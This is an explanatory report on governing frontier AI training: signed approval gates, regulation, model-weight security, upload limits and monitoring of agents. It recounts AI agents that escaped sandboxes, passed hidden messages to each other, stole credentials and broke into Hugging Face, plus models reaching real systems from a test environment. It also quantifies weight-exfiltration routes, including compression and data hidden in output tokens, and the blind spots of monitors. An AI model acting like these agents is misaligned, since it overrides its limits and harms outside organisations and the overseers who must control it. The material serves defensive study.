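A veto that exists only on paper does not stop a job. Even when a job links to an approved safety case, as OpenAI requires for agent jobs, it can differ from the one the reviewers read about. The following design ties the permission to the exact job. It is an illustration and does not describe any company's system.

The training team writes a manifest, a short file that specifies the run. For each large item, the manifest contains a hash, a short number that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

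| Entry in the manifest | Example | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Hash of the training program | The program about to start has this hash |
| Data | Hashes of the tasks and the graders | The files the job loads match |
| Starting weights | Hash of one checkpoint | The run begins from this checkpoint and no other |
| Compute budget | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Use so far is below the limit |
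| End date | 31 January 2027 | The date has not passed |
| Conditions | No internet access, monitor switched on | The cluster's settings agree |

Each approver holds a private key, which is a secret number stored in a separate device. The device combines the key with the manifest to produce a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but producing it takes the private one. The process then runs as follows:

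1. The training team submits the manifest and the safety case.
2. A tool that the team does not control computes the hashes again and turns the manifest into a readable summary.
3. The approvers compare the summary with the safety case and sign the manifest if they agree.
4. The scheduler checks the signatures, hashes, budget and date, and refuses the job if anything is missing or different.
5. It repeats the check whenever the run saves a checkpoint, and stops the run when the budget or the date runs out.

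To enforce the compute budget, the scheduler has to convert it into a unit it can count, such as chip-hours. A chip that runs at 40% of its maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. The example budget therefore allows 2.5 million chip-hours, or a little over ten days on 10,000 chips. If engineers raised the chips' efficiency to 50%, the same chip-hours would give them 25% more compute than the approvers intended. The scheduler could avoid this by counting every chip-hour at full speed, but the team would then have to apply for 2.5 times the compute it expected to use.

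Reinforcement learning complicates the manifest's data entry because the model generates much of its own training data during the run, so no one can compute the data's hash beforehand. The manifest can name only the tasks, the graders and the program that turns attempts into training data. Engineers also fix bugs during long runs, and every fix changes the code's hash and invalidates the signatures. Approvers could offer a faster procedure for small fixes, but they would have to define "small" carefully, because changing a few lines in a grader can alter what the model learns.

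The design depends on separation of duties, meaning no person or account can both request an action and authorise it. The training team can write manifests but not sign them. Approvers can sign but not start jobs. Scheduler administrators hold no signing keys. Agents may prepare a manifest or submit a job if their work requires it, but none of their accounts can reach a signing device. If an agent also drafts the safety case, the approvers need the independent summary even more, because without it they might sign a file whose contents do not match its description.

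OpenAI's individual vetoes correspond to a rule that every approver must sign. The gate then blocks the run whenever one of them is ill or loses a key, and an organisation in a hurry will be tempted to share keys or leave spares unsecured. Named deputies with their own keys are safer. Requiring only two of three signatures would avoid the delay but remove the individual veto, since the other two approvers could outvote the head of safety. A multi-party rule could also apply inside the chips, where the company's administrators have less control.

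Anderson's three requirements for a security check, from his 1972 study, expose what the signatures leave unprotected.

The scheduler needs only the public keys, so someone who breaks into it can't forge a signature. But they could replace the list of accepted keys or remove the check. To prevent this, changes to the checking program and the key list must also require signatures from people other than the administrators who install them.

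Making sure that the check is always invoked is harder. Researchers often log in to machines directly to try something out, and a company may rent chips from several cloud providers with separate schedulers. If any machine can train a large model without going through the check, a training run can start without approval, however strict the main scheduler is.

A program that verifies signatures and compares hashes can be short enough for people to analyse completely, but a scheduler for a large cluster cannot. It would therefore be better to put these checks in a small separate program that controls whether machines may start work. The scheduler would then require its permission like any other program.

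Even a gate that passed all three tests would enforce only what the approvers signed. Whether their approval was sound depends on their judgement and on how free they were to refuse.

### When the developer approves itself

A company can relax a rule it sets for itself, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the policy's pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

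Anthropic reasoned that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because less careful companies would then set the pace and the one that stopped would lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. This may well be right about the effects of a single company's pause, but the same reasoning applies to almost any refusal by a company with close rivals. A rule about whether a model is safe enough then also depends on what competitors are doing, and the company that wants to continue judges both.

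OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause of this type. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not increase. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework while its models approach or cross the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes announced so far make its safeguards tougher, but they also show that a developer can rewrite its own approval rules just as those rules begin to apply.

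Pressure can also influence decisions without any change to the rules. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, an article by The New York Times, describes two employees who told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The two employees could only give a warning, and an individual veto might have changed the outcome.

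A dissenting report also depends on people feeling safe enough to write one. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers. Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's statement that they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The three warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking openly. According to Hindustan Times's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they also disputed the company's account and said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the public statements. Whoever is right, an employee who writes the case against a run still depends on a company that wants the run to succeed.

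OpenAI has one approver with some distance from its management, the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the authority to halt releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site that opposed the company's restructuring, writes that the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval over the company's actions. That is stronger than an advisory role, but the concrete power both sources describe is stopping a release, which comes after the training is over.

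Self-approval has some value. OpenAI held back its largest run and paused many other jobs though no law required it to. The weakness is that the people who impose a pause can also lift it, and outsiders have to take their reasons largely on trust.

### What the law requires before training

No law in the EU or the United States appears to require developers to get permission before training a general-purpose model, though governments have some power over a model once it exists.

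The EU has the broadest standing powers. Its AI Act makes a risk policy like OpenAI's mandatory for developers of frontier models, as Fortune noted. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine developers that do not comply. The possibility of losing the European market may influence what a company trains. But the company can start training without the Commission's approval, and withdrawing a model from the market does not by itself stop work on its successor.

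OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet the EU's and California's rules, applies its risk process mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight.

Among the American state laws, New York's requirement to file a statement comes closest to a permit. Newer bills would mostly improve the supply of credible inspectors. When Lehane wrote in September 2026, California's legislature had passed two such bills, and both awaited the governor's decision. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards of independence and accountability for AI auditors. As Lehane describes them, neither bill would require an assessor to approve a training run.

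A court could impose something closer to an approval gate on one company. Zvi reports that Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party approves its guardrails. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies. Some commentators doubt that the request would survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

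A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary way for companies to cooperate with the government on deploying frontier models. Later that month, one developer showed the government a new model before launch and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners, according to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. This process resembled a review before release.

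The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reported. Britain has taken a similar approach. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers and wants to help the industry develop standards.

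### The Commerce Department's control over access

The strongest use of government power so far has been to control who could use two models after they were trained. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody.

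A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It did not address exemptions for Fable 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

The letters relied on export law, and Mayer Brown's lawyers found the legal basis novel in two ways. The department treated an AI model as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had applied to model weights. It also treated remote access to a model as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to grant the power the department seemed to assume it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

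The directive has limited value as a precedent for a gate on capability growth because it did not stop Anthropic from training further models. Under a broad reading, it might affect training indirectly, because foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could need licences. Mayer Brown's lawyers also offer a narrower reading, in which the department only wanted to control the models' offensive abilities. The case does show that a government can make a company switch off a model within days if the government has a legal tool that seems to apply and the company complies.

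### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators could give an approver better evidence without holding any formal power. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to accept embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is examining alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training.

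Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Three executives reading the same safety case may lack this kind of direct evidence. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, and it links them to its commitment under the White House accord.

The terms for publishing results are more restrictive. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level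 access.

Anthropic's arrangement gives METR staff "employee-like access" to offices, hardware and internal tools, but excludes categories such as model architectures, the internal designs of its models, because of the risk of leaks. Hindustan Times also reported that in an earlier pilot OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Excluding architectures may matter for approvals, since the researchers OpenAI dismissed were worried about new designs that could make models more capable and harder to understand.

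The evaluators' published role is to investigate and report, and the developer still decides whether a run continues. Without waiting for a law, a company could strengthen the arrangement by giving an outside evaluator one of the signing keys. The company would then have to accept that an organisation it does not control could stop its most valuable project.

### The case for licensing, and the case against

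A licensing law would make outside approval compulsory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the Commerce directive but accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, because private companies should not decide what risks society has to bear. Zvi adds that some damage from an experiment might be acceptable if it could never exceed what the company can pay, and the company did pay. If the possible damage is unbounded, compensation afterwards can't make up for it, so there is more reason to require permission first.

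Licensing would also shift the burden of proof. Sean Heelan, whom Zvi quotes, describes OpenAI's default position as being that reinforcement learning must take place and the company tries to minimise incidents. He thinks the public should instead expect training to take place only if the company can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. A licence would put that expectation into law, but no honest applicant could promise zero risk, so the law would have to set an acceptable level.

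Lehane's essay shows that OpenAI itself wants mandatory national rules based on capabilities. He writes that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules today, and he wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He calls for common tests and independent assessments but does not propose a permit for each training run.

One objection is that a licensing authority would have arbitrary power, as the June directive did in Transformer's description. The government acted without a formal testing process or agreed threshold, after a report, apparently from Amazon, about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Customers had already started to use the model, and an existing dispute between the government and the company made the government's motives hard to judge. A statute could reduce these problems with published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal,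 but the decision would still require judgement because nobody has a precise test for whether a training run is safe.

Secrecy makes that judgement hard to check. Reviewers need details that a company regards as its most valuable property and that thieves or foreign governments want. If the authority keeps its evidence secret, the public cannot tell whether a refusal was political or an approval was a favour. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The redactions at OpenAI suggest that it will be easier to agree on giving auditors access than on publishing what they find. A workable compromise might be to disclose the full reasons to a court or a second public body, and a shortened version to everyone else.

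Large companies could also benefit from licensing, because they can afford the staff, tests and security that an application would need. Lehane warns against entrenching incumbents and wants frontier rules to apply only to the handful of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems. This would protect small developers, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the full cost just as it began to compete, under requirements the incumbents would have helped to design. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

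Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a more basic criticism of approval by safety case. He considers proposals that would require a company to convince third-party auditors before it deploys a model, and to halt development if they remain unconvinced. He argues that such a system may act too late, like a driver who first tests the brakes at the edge of a cliff, and that it ignores other dangers, such as the theft of a new training method from a company that never deploys a dangerous model.

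Requiring approval for each increment of training would partly address the first of these points, because it would restrain training earlier, but it would do little about stolen methods.

Westover's other main objection, which is harder to meet, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, what a convincing safety argument for a dangerously capable model would look like. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while facing strong pressure to let progress continue, and he expects that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. An approver should refuse a run when the applicant can't make the case, but an authority that refused every frontier run would be imposing a moratorium and would need political support for it. Without that support, the authority would probably lower its standard of evidence until some applications could pass.

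## Controlling access to computing power and model weights

A signed approval controls a training run only on machines that check for the signature, so somebody can bypass it by copying the weights to a cluster that doesn't check or by getting chips from an owner who doesn't.

Stolen weights are especially useful because they contain the results of a very large computation. A group with only 1,000 chips, each working at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about nine and a half years to repeat the earlier example's pretraining run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the stolen weights, the same group could go straight to reinforcement learning and use the example budget of 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 104 days. Running a stolen model costs very little. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, cites an estimate of less than half a US cent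 per thousand tokens.

### Who may use the chips

Inside a developer's own cluster, control starts with job identity. The scheduler gives each job a credential that names its team, project and approval, and the storage system checks this credential before releasing any files, so a job can't load weights under another job's identity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related rule from spring 2026 that requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Such rules hinder quick, informal work. Researchers often share accounts or rely on old tools that have no identity of their own, and someone has to rebuild or retire those tools.

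A quota limits how much compute a project may use. A quota of 50,000 chip-hours a week allows plenty of small experiments, but a project would need 50 weeks to use the 2.5 million chip-hours of the example reinforcement learning run. Quotas can therefore slow capability growth that comes from many small runs, which a threshold for each run misses. The scheduler has to count usage by project rather than by account, because otherwise a person or agent with several accounts could combine their allowances. Quotas are awkward for teams whose work comes in bursts, such as a large test before a deadline.

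Credentials that expire after an hour limit the damage from theft because a thief can't use them for long. Each renewal also lets the system check that the approval still stands. But a failed renewal can interrupt a long run. The example run, which lasts 250 hours on 10,000 chips, would need about 250 renewals. If one renewal in a thousand failed at random, the run would have a 22% chance of at least one interruption. Engineers can reduce this risk by renewing early and retrying, but a system that denies access when renewal fails will still sometimes stop legitimate work.

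Administrators often have permanent access to systems they rarely use. A company can remove this standing access and grant permission for one task at a time, recording who asked and why, so that a stolen account no longer gives access to everything. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. However, if a cluster fails at night, nobody may be awake to grant access. An emergency account solves that problem, but it bypasses the normal checks, so the company has to guard it as closely as the weights.

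Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so any connection to the outside needs an explicit exception. This makes it much harder for a job to upload weights or control rented chips elsewhere. But research code constantly downloads software packages and datasets, and every exception is a possible way out. In the Hugging Face incident, an internal service for installing packages, which had its own internet access, was the first layer to fail. OpenAI has since designed its network controls so that breaking into a single job or service isn't enough to reach the internet.

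Someone also has to check that internet access is actually blocked. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems from a test environment run by another company. Internet access had been left on by mistake, so the models didn't have to bypass any isolation to get online. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

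### Customer checks by cloud providers

A developer's internal rules do not cover chips that someone rents elsewhere. Cloud providers can close part of this gap by checking who their large customers are, who owns them and what they want the chips for. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required the operator of a large cluster to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down their jobs promptly. To support an approval gate, a provider could also ask for the signed manifest before it assigns a large block of chips.

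These checks make it harder to rent a large cluster under a false name. They are less likely to catch a group that already has stolen weights, because renting 1,000 chips for 104 days may look like an ordinary commercial order. To notice such a group, a provider would have to add up each customer's use over months and across related companies. The provider can easily count chips and hours, but usually can't tell what a customer is computing without looking at confidential code and data.

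Checks also delay start-ups and universities, and they force customers to reveal plans to a provider that may be a competitor. A lower threshold would catch more unapproved runs but subject more customers to these delays and disclosures. No threshold helps if the group owns its chips or rents them in a country without such rules. Limits built into the chips might work in those cases.

### RAND's five security levels

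Developers and policymakers often describe the security of model weights using five levels that RAND defined after interviewing 32 experts. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop. RAND lists example measures for each level but doesn't present them as a complete standard.

The newer draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the highest level, SL5, in detail. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The SL5 measures in the table come from this draft.

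| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption in use where available |
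| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, and sealed areas within it for the weights |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort an attacker is willing to make. RAND's SL4 covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an effort comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

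An approval gate needs at least SL3, because SL2 does not protect against insiders. Insiders here include both a developer in a hurry and an AI agent working on the cluster.

### Storing and using weights

Keeping fewer copies of the model weights is the first step, because every copy needs its own protection. RAND recommends gathering all copies on a small number of monitored systems and calls this a prerequisite for many other controls. This is less convenient, because researchers can't keep a checkpoint beside each experiment and companies can't freely move weights between data centres.

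People can do most work on a model without reading its weights. They send it an input and receive an output, or submit a training job and receive the results. A hardened interface allows these operations but provides no command for copying the weight files. RAND wants the code behind such an interface to be small and simple, which is also Anderson's third requirement for a security check. Thiergart and colleagues go further and allow only tested, signed code in the sealed areas that hold the weights. They ban interactive coding there, so a researcher debugging a run or studying the model's internals has to prepare each step in advance.

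Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes both kinds of encryption, along with approval by several people, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing aims to keep the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware, where the computer's operating system and administrators can't reach them.

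Current AI chips only partly achieve this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the separate central processor, and that manufacturers leave physical attacks out of their commercial threat models. Current systems also do not prevent someone from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data.

Encryption can require two people to unlock model weights. Suppose the weights are encrypted with a secret 256-bit key K. One custodian receives a random string R of the same length, and the other receives K ⊕ R, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Combining the two shares recovers the key, since R ⊕ (K ⊕ R) = K. Either share alone reveals nothing about K, because it is compatible with every possible key. The custodians should combine their shares only inside a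 protected device. Otherwise, one of them could keep the whole key after the first use.

Requiring two people slows down urgent work, and two colleagues may collude or approve each other's requests out of habit. The American security standard behind the SL5 draft suggests rotating the approvers and considering what happens when someone has to act immediately. An approval gate can reduce delays in urgent cases by requiring two people to release weights or start a run, but only one to stop a run.

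### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company had concluded that its new model Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its usual methods of access control were inadequate for the number of agents working internally.

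Anthropic also retired old infrastructure and shared services, tightened its isolated environments and expanded logging on its machines. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations, especially those that other companies ran.

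After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and decided workload by workload what could resume. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first.

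OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company was "further controlling access to model weights" and had quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible for the incident. It doesn't specify how many people or accounts could still access the weights of other models. Both companies' accounts are self-reported, and neither company gives its security level on RAND's scale.

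No outside body appears to have published a rating of a named laboratory against these levels. The SL5 draft, from March 2026, comes closest to an outside assessment of the industry, though security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. Its task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft describes some of its requirements as significant departures from current practice, and leaves open whether a private company can vet employees well enough without a government's help. These points suggest the top level is still years away, but they don't establish whether any laboratory has reached SL3 or SL4.

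### How long an upload limit can delay a theft

Model weights are unusually large for secrets. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If the hardware at a cluster's boundary lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, an attacker who controls every computer inside and uses the entire allowance still needs 200 days to send the whole file. A device that only counts bytes can also be simple enough for people to analyse completely.

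Ryan Greenblatt set out this approach in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He gave it about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to physically break into the data centre, and a 60% chance of being a useful extra defence. Anthropic has since adopted upload limits, according to a summary by Roy Rinberg, a researcher who works on related defences with a member of Anthropic's staff.

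Attackers can compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that attackers could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss if they are willing to repair the model afterwards with further training. Stealing a model then takes T = M / (cU) days, where M is the model's size, c is the compression factor and U is the daily limit. If defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The table uses the 2 TB model, the 10 GB limit and a 2% chance of detection per day.

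| Compression | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2% |
| 16 times | 12.5 | 78% |
| 100 times | 2 | 96% |

To restore the 200 days, the developer would have to lower the limit to 625 megabytes a day in the second case and 100 in the third. These compression factors are uncertain for frontier models. Brown and colleagues mainly tested models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller one lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test at 16-fold compression. The higher factors are based partly on measurements of how accurately compression preserves larger models' weights, without fully testing the repaired models.

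A research cluster can probably work under a tight limit on outgoing data, since it mostly needs to send out results, logs and code. But sending its own checkpoint to a second site over the network would take at least 200 days. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry larger transfers on encrypted disks, and they recognise that this might make training across several sites infeasible.

By contrast, a large public service that sends out a trillion tokens a day at about 2 bytes each already emits 2 TB, the size of the entire model. A limit high enough for its customers would in principle also allow one full copy of the model to leave every day.

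The developer can compress the service's outputs too. In Greenblatt's scheme, the data centre and a server outside it both run a weaker model whose theft would matter less. The weaker model predicts the text, and the data centre sends only corrections to its predictions. At one bit per token, a trillion tokens take up 125 GB, and stealing the uncompressed model within that allowance takes 16 days. At 0.1 bits per token, they take up 12.5 GB, and the theft takes 160 days. Small experiments for Greenblatt's post got below one bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

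Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model shorten its answers before compressing them, which reduced the text to about 3% of its original size, or about one bit per token at roughly four bytes of text per token. The user then receives the shorter answer instead of the original wording. At that rate, an attacker who compresses the weights 16-fold would still need only one day to extract them, so output compression alone doesn't make the limit effective for a service of this size. Greenblatt later found his proposal less compelling because developers had started to build smaller models.

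Another defence is to check whether outputs came from the model. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use a separate trusted server to repeat the model's calculations with the same random numbers. Text altered to carry hidden data will tend to differ from what the model would have written. For a service that sends out about 1 TB of data a day, they estimate that this extends the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200. They tested models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters.

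The method detects tampering and limits how much information can leave unnoticed, but some can still leak. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), a related test failed to catch some attacks within 250 responses when they hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. Such a low rate would greatly slow the theft of a whole model, but at 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit password or encryption key fits into fewer than 9,000 tokens.

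### An agent that already has access

An AI agent that already works on the developer's cluster could carry out an unapproved run there without moving the weights, so an upload limit would not stop it. Greenblatt noted a similar gap for human attackers, who could secretly use a model inside the data centre without stealing it.

Checking outputs may not help either. The method from Rinberg and Karvonen's team assumes someone has tampered with the software that runs the model. They state that it offers no protection if revealing the weights is the model's own intended behaviour, because the trusted server would then reproduce the same output.

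Narrow permissions are more useful here. An agent that needs answers from a model can use the interface without access to the weight files, and one that writes training code can submit it for testing and signing without permission to run it next to the weights. The SL5 draft makes a similar separation, with AI-generated experiments running in confined machines outside the sealed areas. Separating the work this way slows automated research, where much of the benefit comes from an agent trying something, seeing the result and trying again at once.

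Some protections against human insiders don't carry over to agents. Interviews, references and legal penalties do little to vet or deter a model. Two agents running the same weights may make the same mistake, so two-person access has to involve two people. A credential that expires after an hour limits what a person can do, but a fast agent may be able to take thousands of actions in that time.

Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as an insider threat. Their draft has no measures specifically for such models yet, but they expect the defences needed to overlap substantially with those against hostile states. That overlap seems plausible for isolated networks and signed code, but less so for the personnel rules.

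Anthropic treats the risk of its own models breaking out of its systems as separate from the risk of weight theft. It automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An agent may misuse a permission it needs for its work, so in addition to access controls, people or automated systems need to monitor how it uses that permission.

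### Weights that anyone can download

None of these protections work on a model whose developer has published the weights. RAND excludes such models from its security levels because securing individual copies no longer has any value. Anyone can download the files and continue training without asking the developer. The developer can therefore apply an approval gate to that model only before publishing it. A leak has the same effect, and by 2024 RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time.

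An authority could still control the chips used to train an open model, but small improvements need few chips. With 100 chips, a fine-tuning run of 10²² FLOP takes less than three days, and a run that small is far below what most customer checks would detect. The problem grows as open models approach the frontier. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the capabilities its agents had shown in the Hugging Face incident.

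Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, can also leak without the weights. A later RAND report finds them much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. An engineer can't memorise 2 TB of weights, but can remember a better training method and use it at another company. That company can then train its own model on its own chips, even if the first company's weights stay secure.

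## Monitoring agents in the training cluster and stopping a run

An agent can misuse the permissions it needs for its work, so developers have to watch what it does with them and be able to stop a run when something goes wrong.

Some controls prevent an action. Examples include a sandbox without a network connection and a program that inspects each command before it runs. Other controls detect an action and raise an alarm, usually after it has taken effect. Prevention matters most for irreversible harm, such as sending weights to an outside server. But a preventive check must finish in moments, often with only a single command to go on, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Detection can take longer and cover a whole session, which helps when every step looks harmless by itself.

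When a control relies on detection, the agent keeps working for a time T = d + r + s, where d is the time until an alert, r is the time people take to decide what to do, and s is the time until the stop takes effect. If T is an hour, an agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces another 360,000 tokens. In two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, r was much longer than people had planned for.

### The Hugging Face incident

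In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability, so it had to rely mostly on isolated test environments, called sandboxes, for protection. OpenAI intended the sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and, in most tests, apart from each other. The agents could still reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

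Both barriers failed. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), agents used the package service to leave each other messages and to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to their test tasks. An internal research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

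| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first known message for other agents | Nothing, as far as its account shows |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
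| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the package service | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back online and broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | It asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began to stop the runs |
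| 20 July | Investigators connected the agents to the breach | It informed Hugging Face and blocked the test |

The decisive alert came 68 days after the first message and 90 days after an even earlier trace, a file that an agent wrote to the package service on 20 April.

OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour but wasn't running them on these tests. This explains only part of the delay, because people did notice some of the activity. The alert of 27 June worked, and the responders found the message board, but they let the run continue. More monitoring would not have changed that decision without a rule about whom to tell and when to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company admitting that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

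The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert that exposed the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. Much of the intrusion took place in those five and a half hours, when agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

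The company has since reviewed its models' past activity more widely. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### What OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor

The monitoring that OpenAI now requires for tool-using models at least as capable as Sol has several stages, so cheap checks can cover a lot of activity and expensive ones can concentrate on the suspicious part. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* describe the version that OpenAI published on 29 October:

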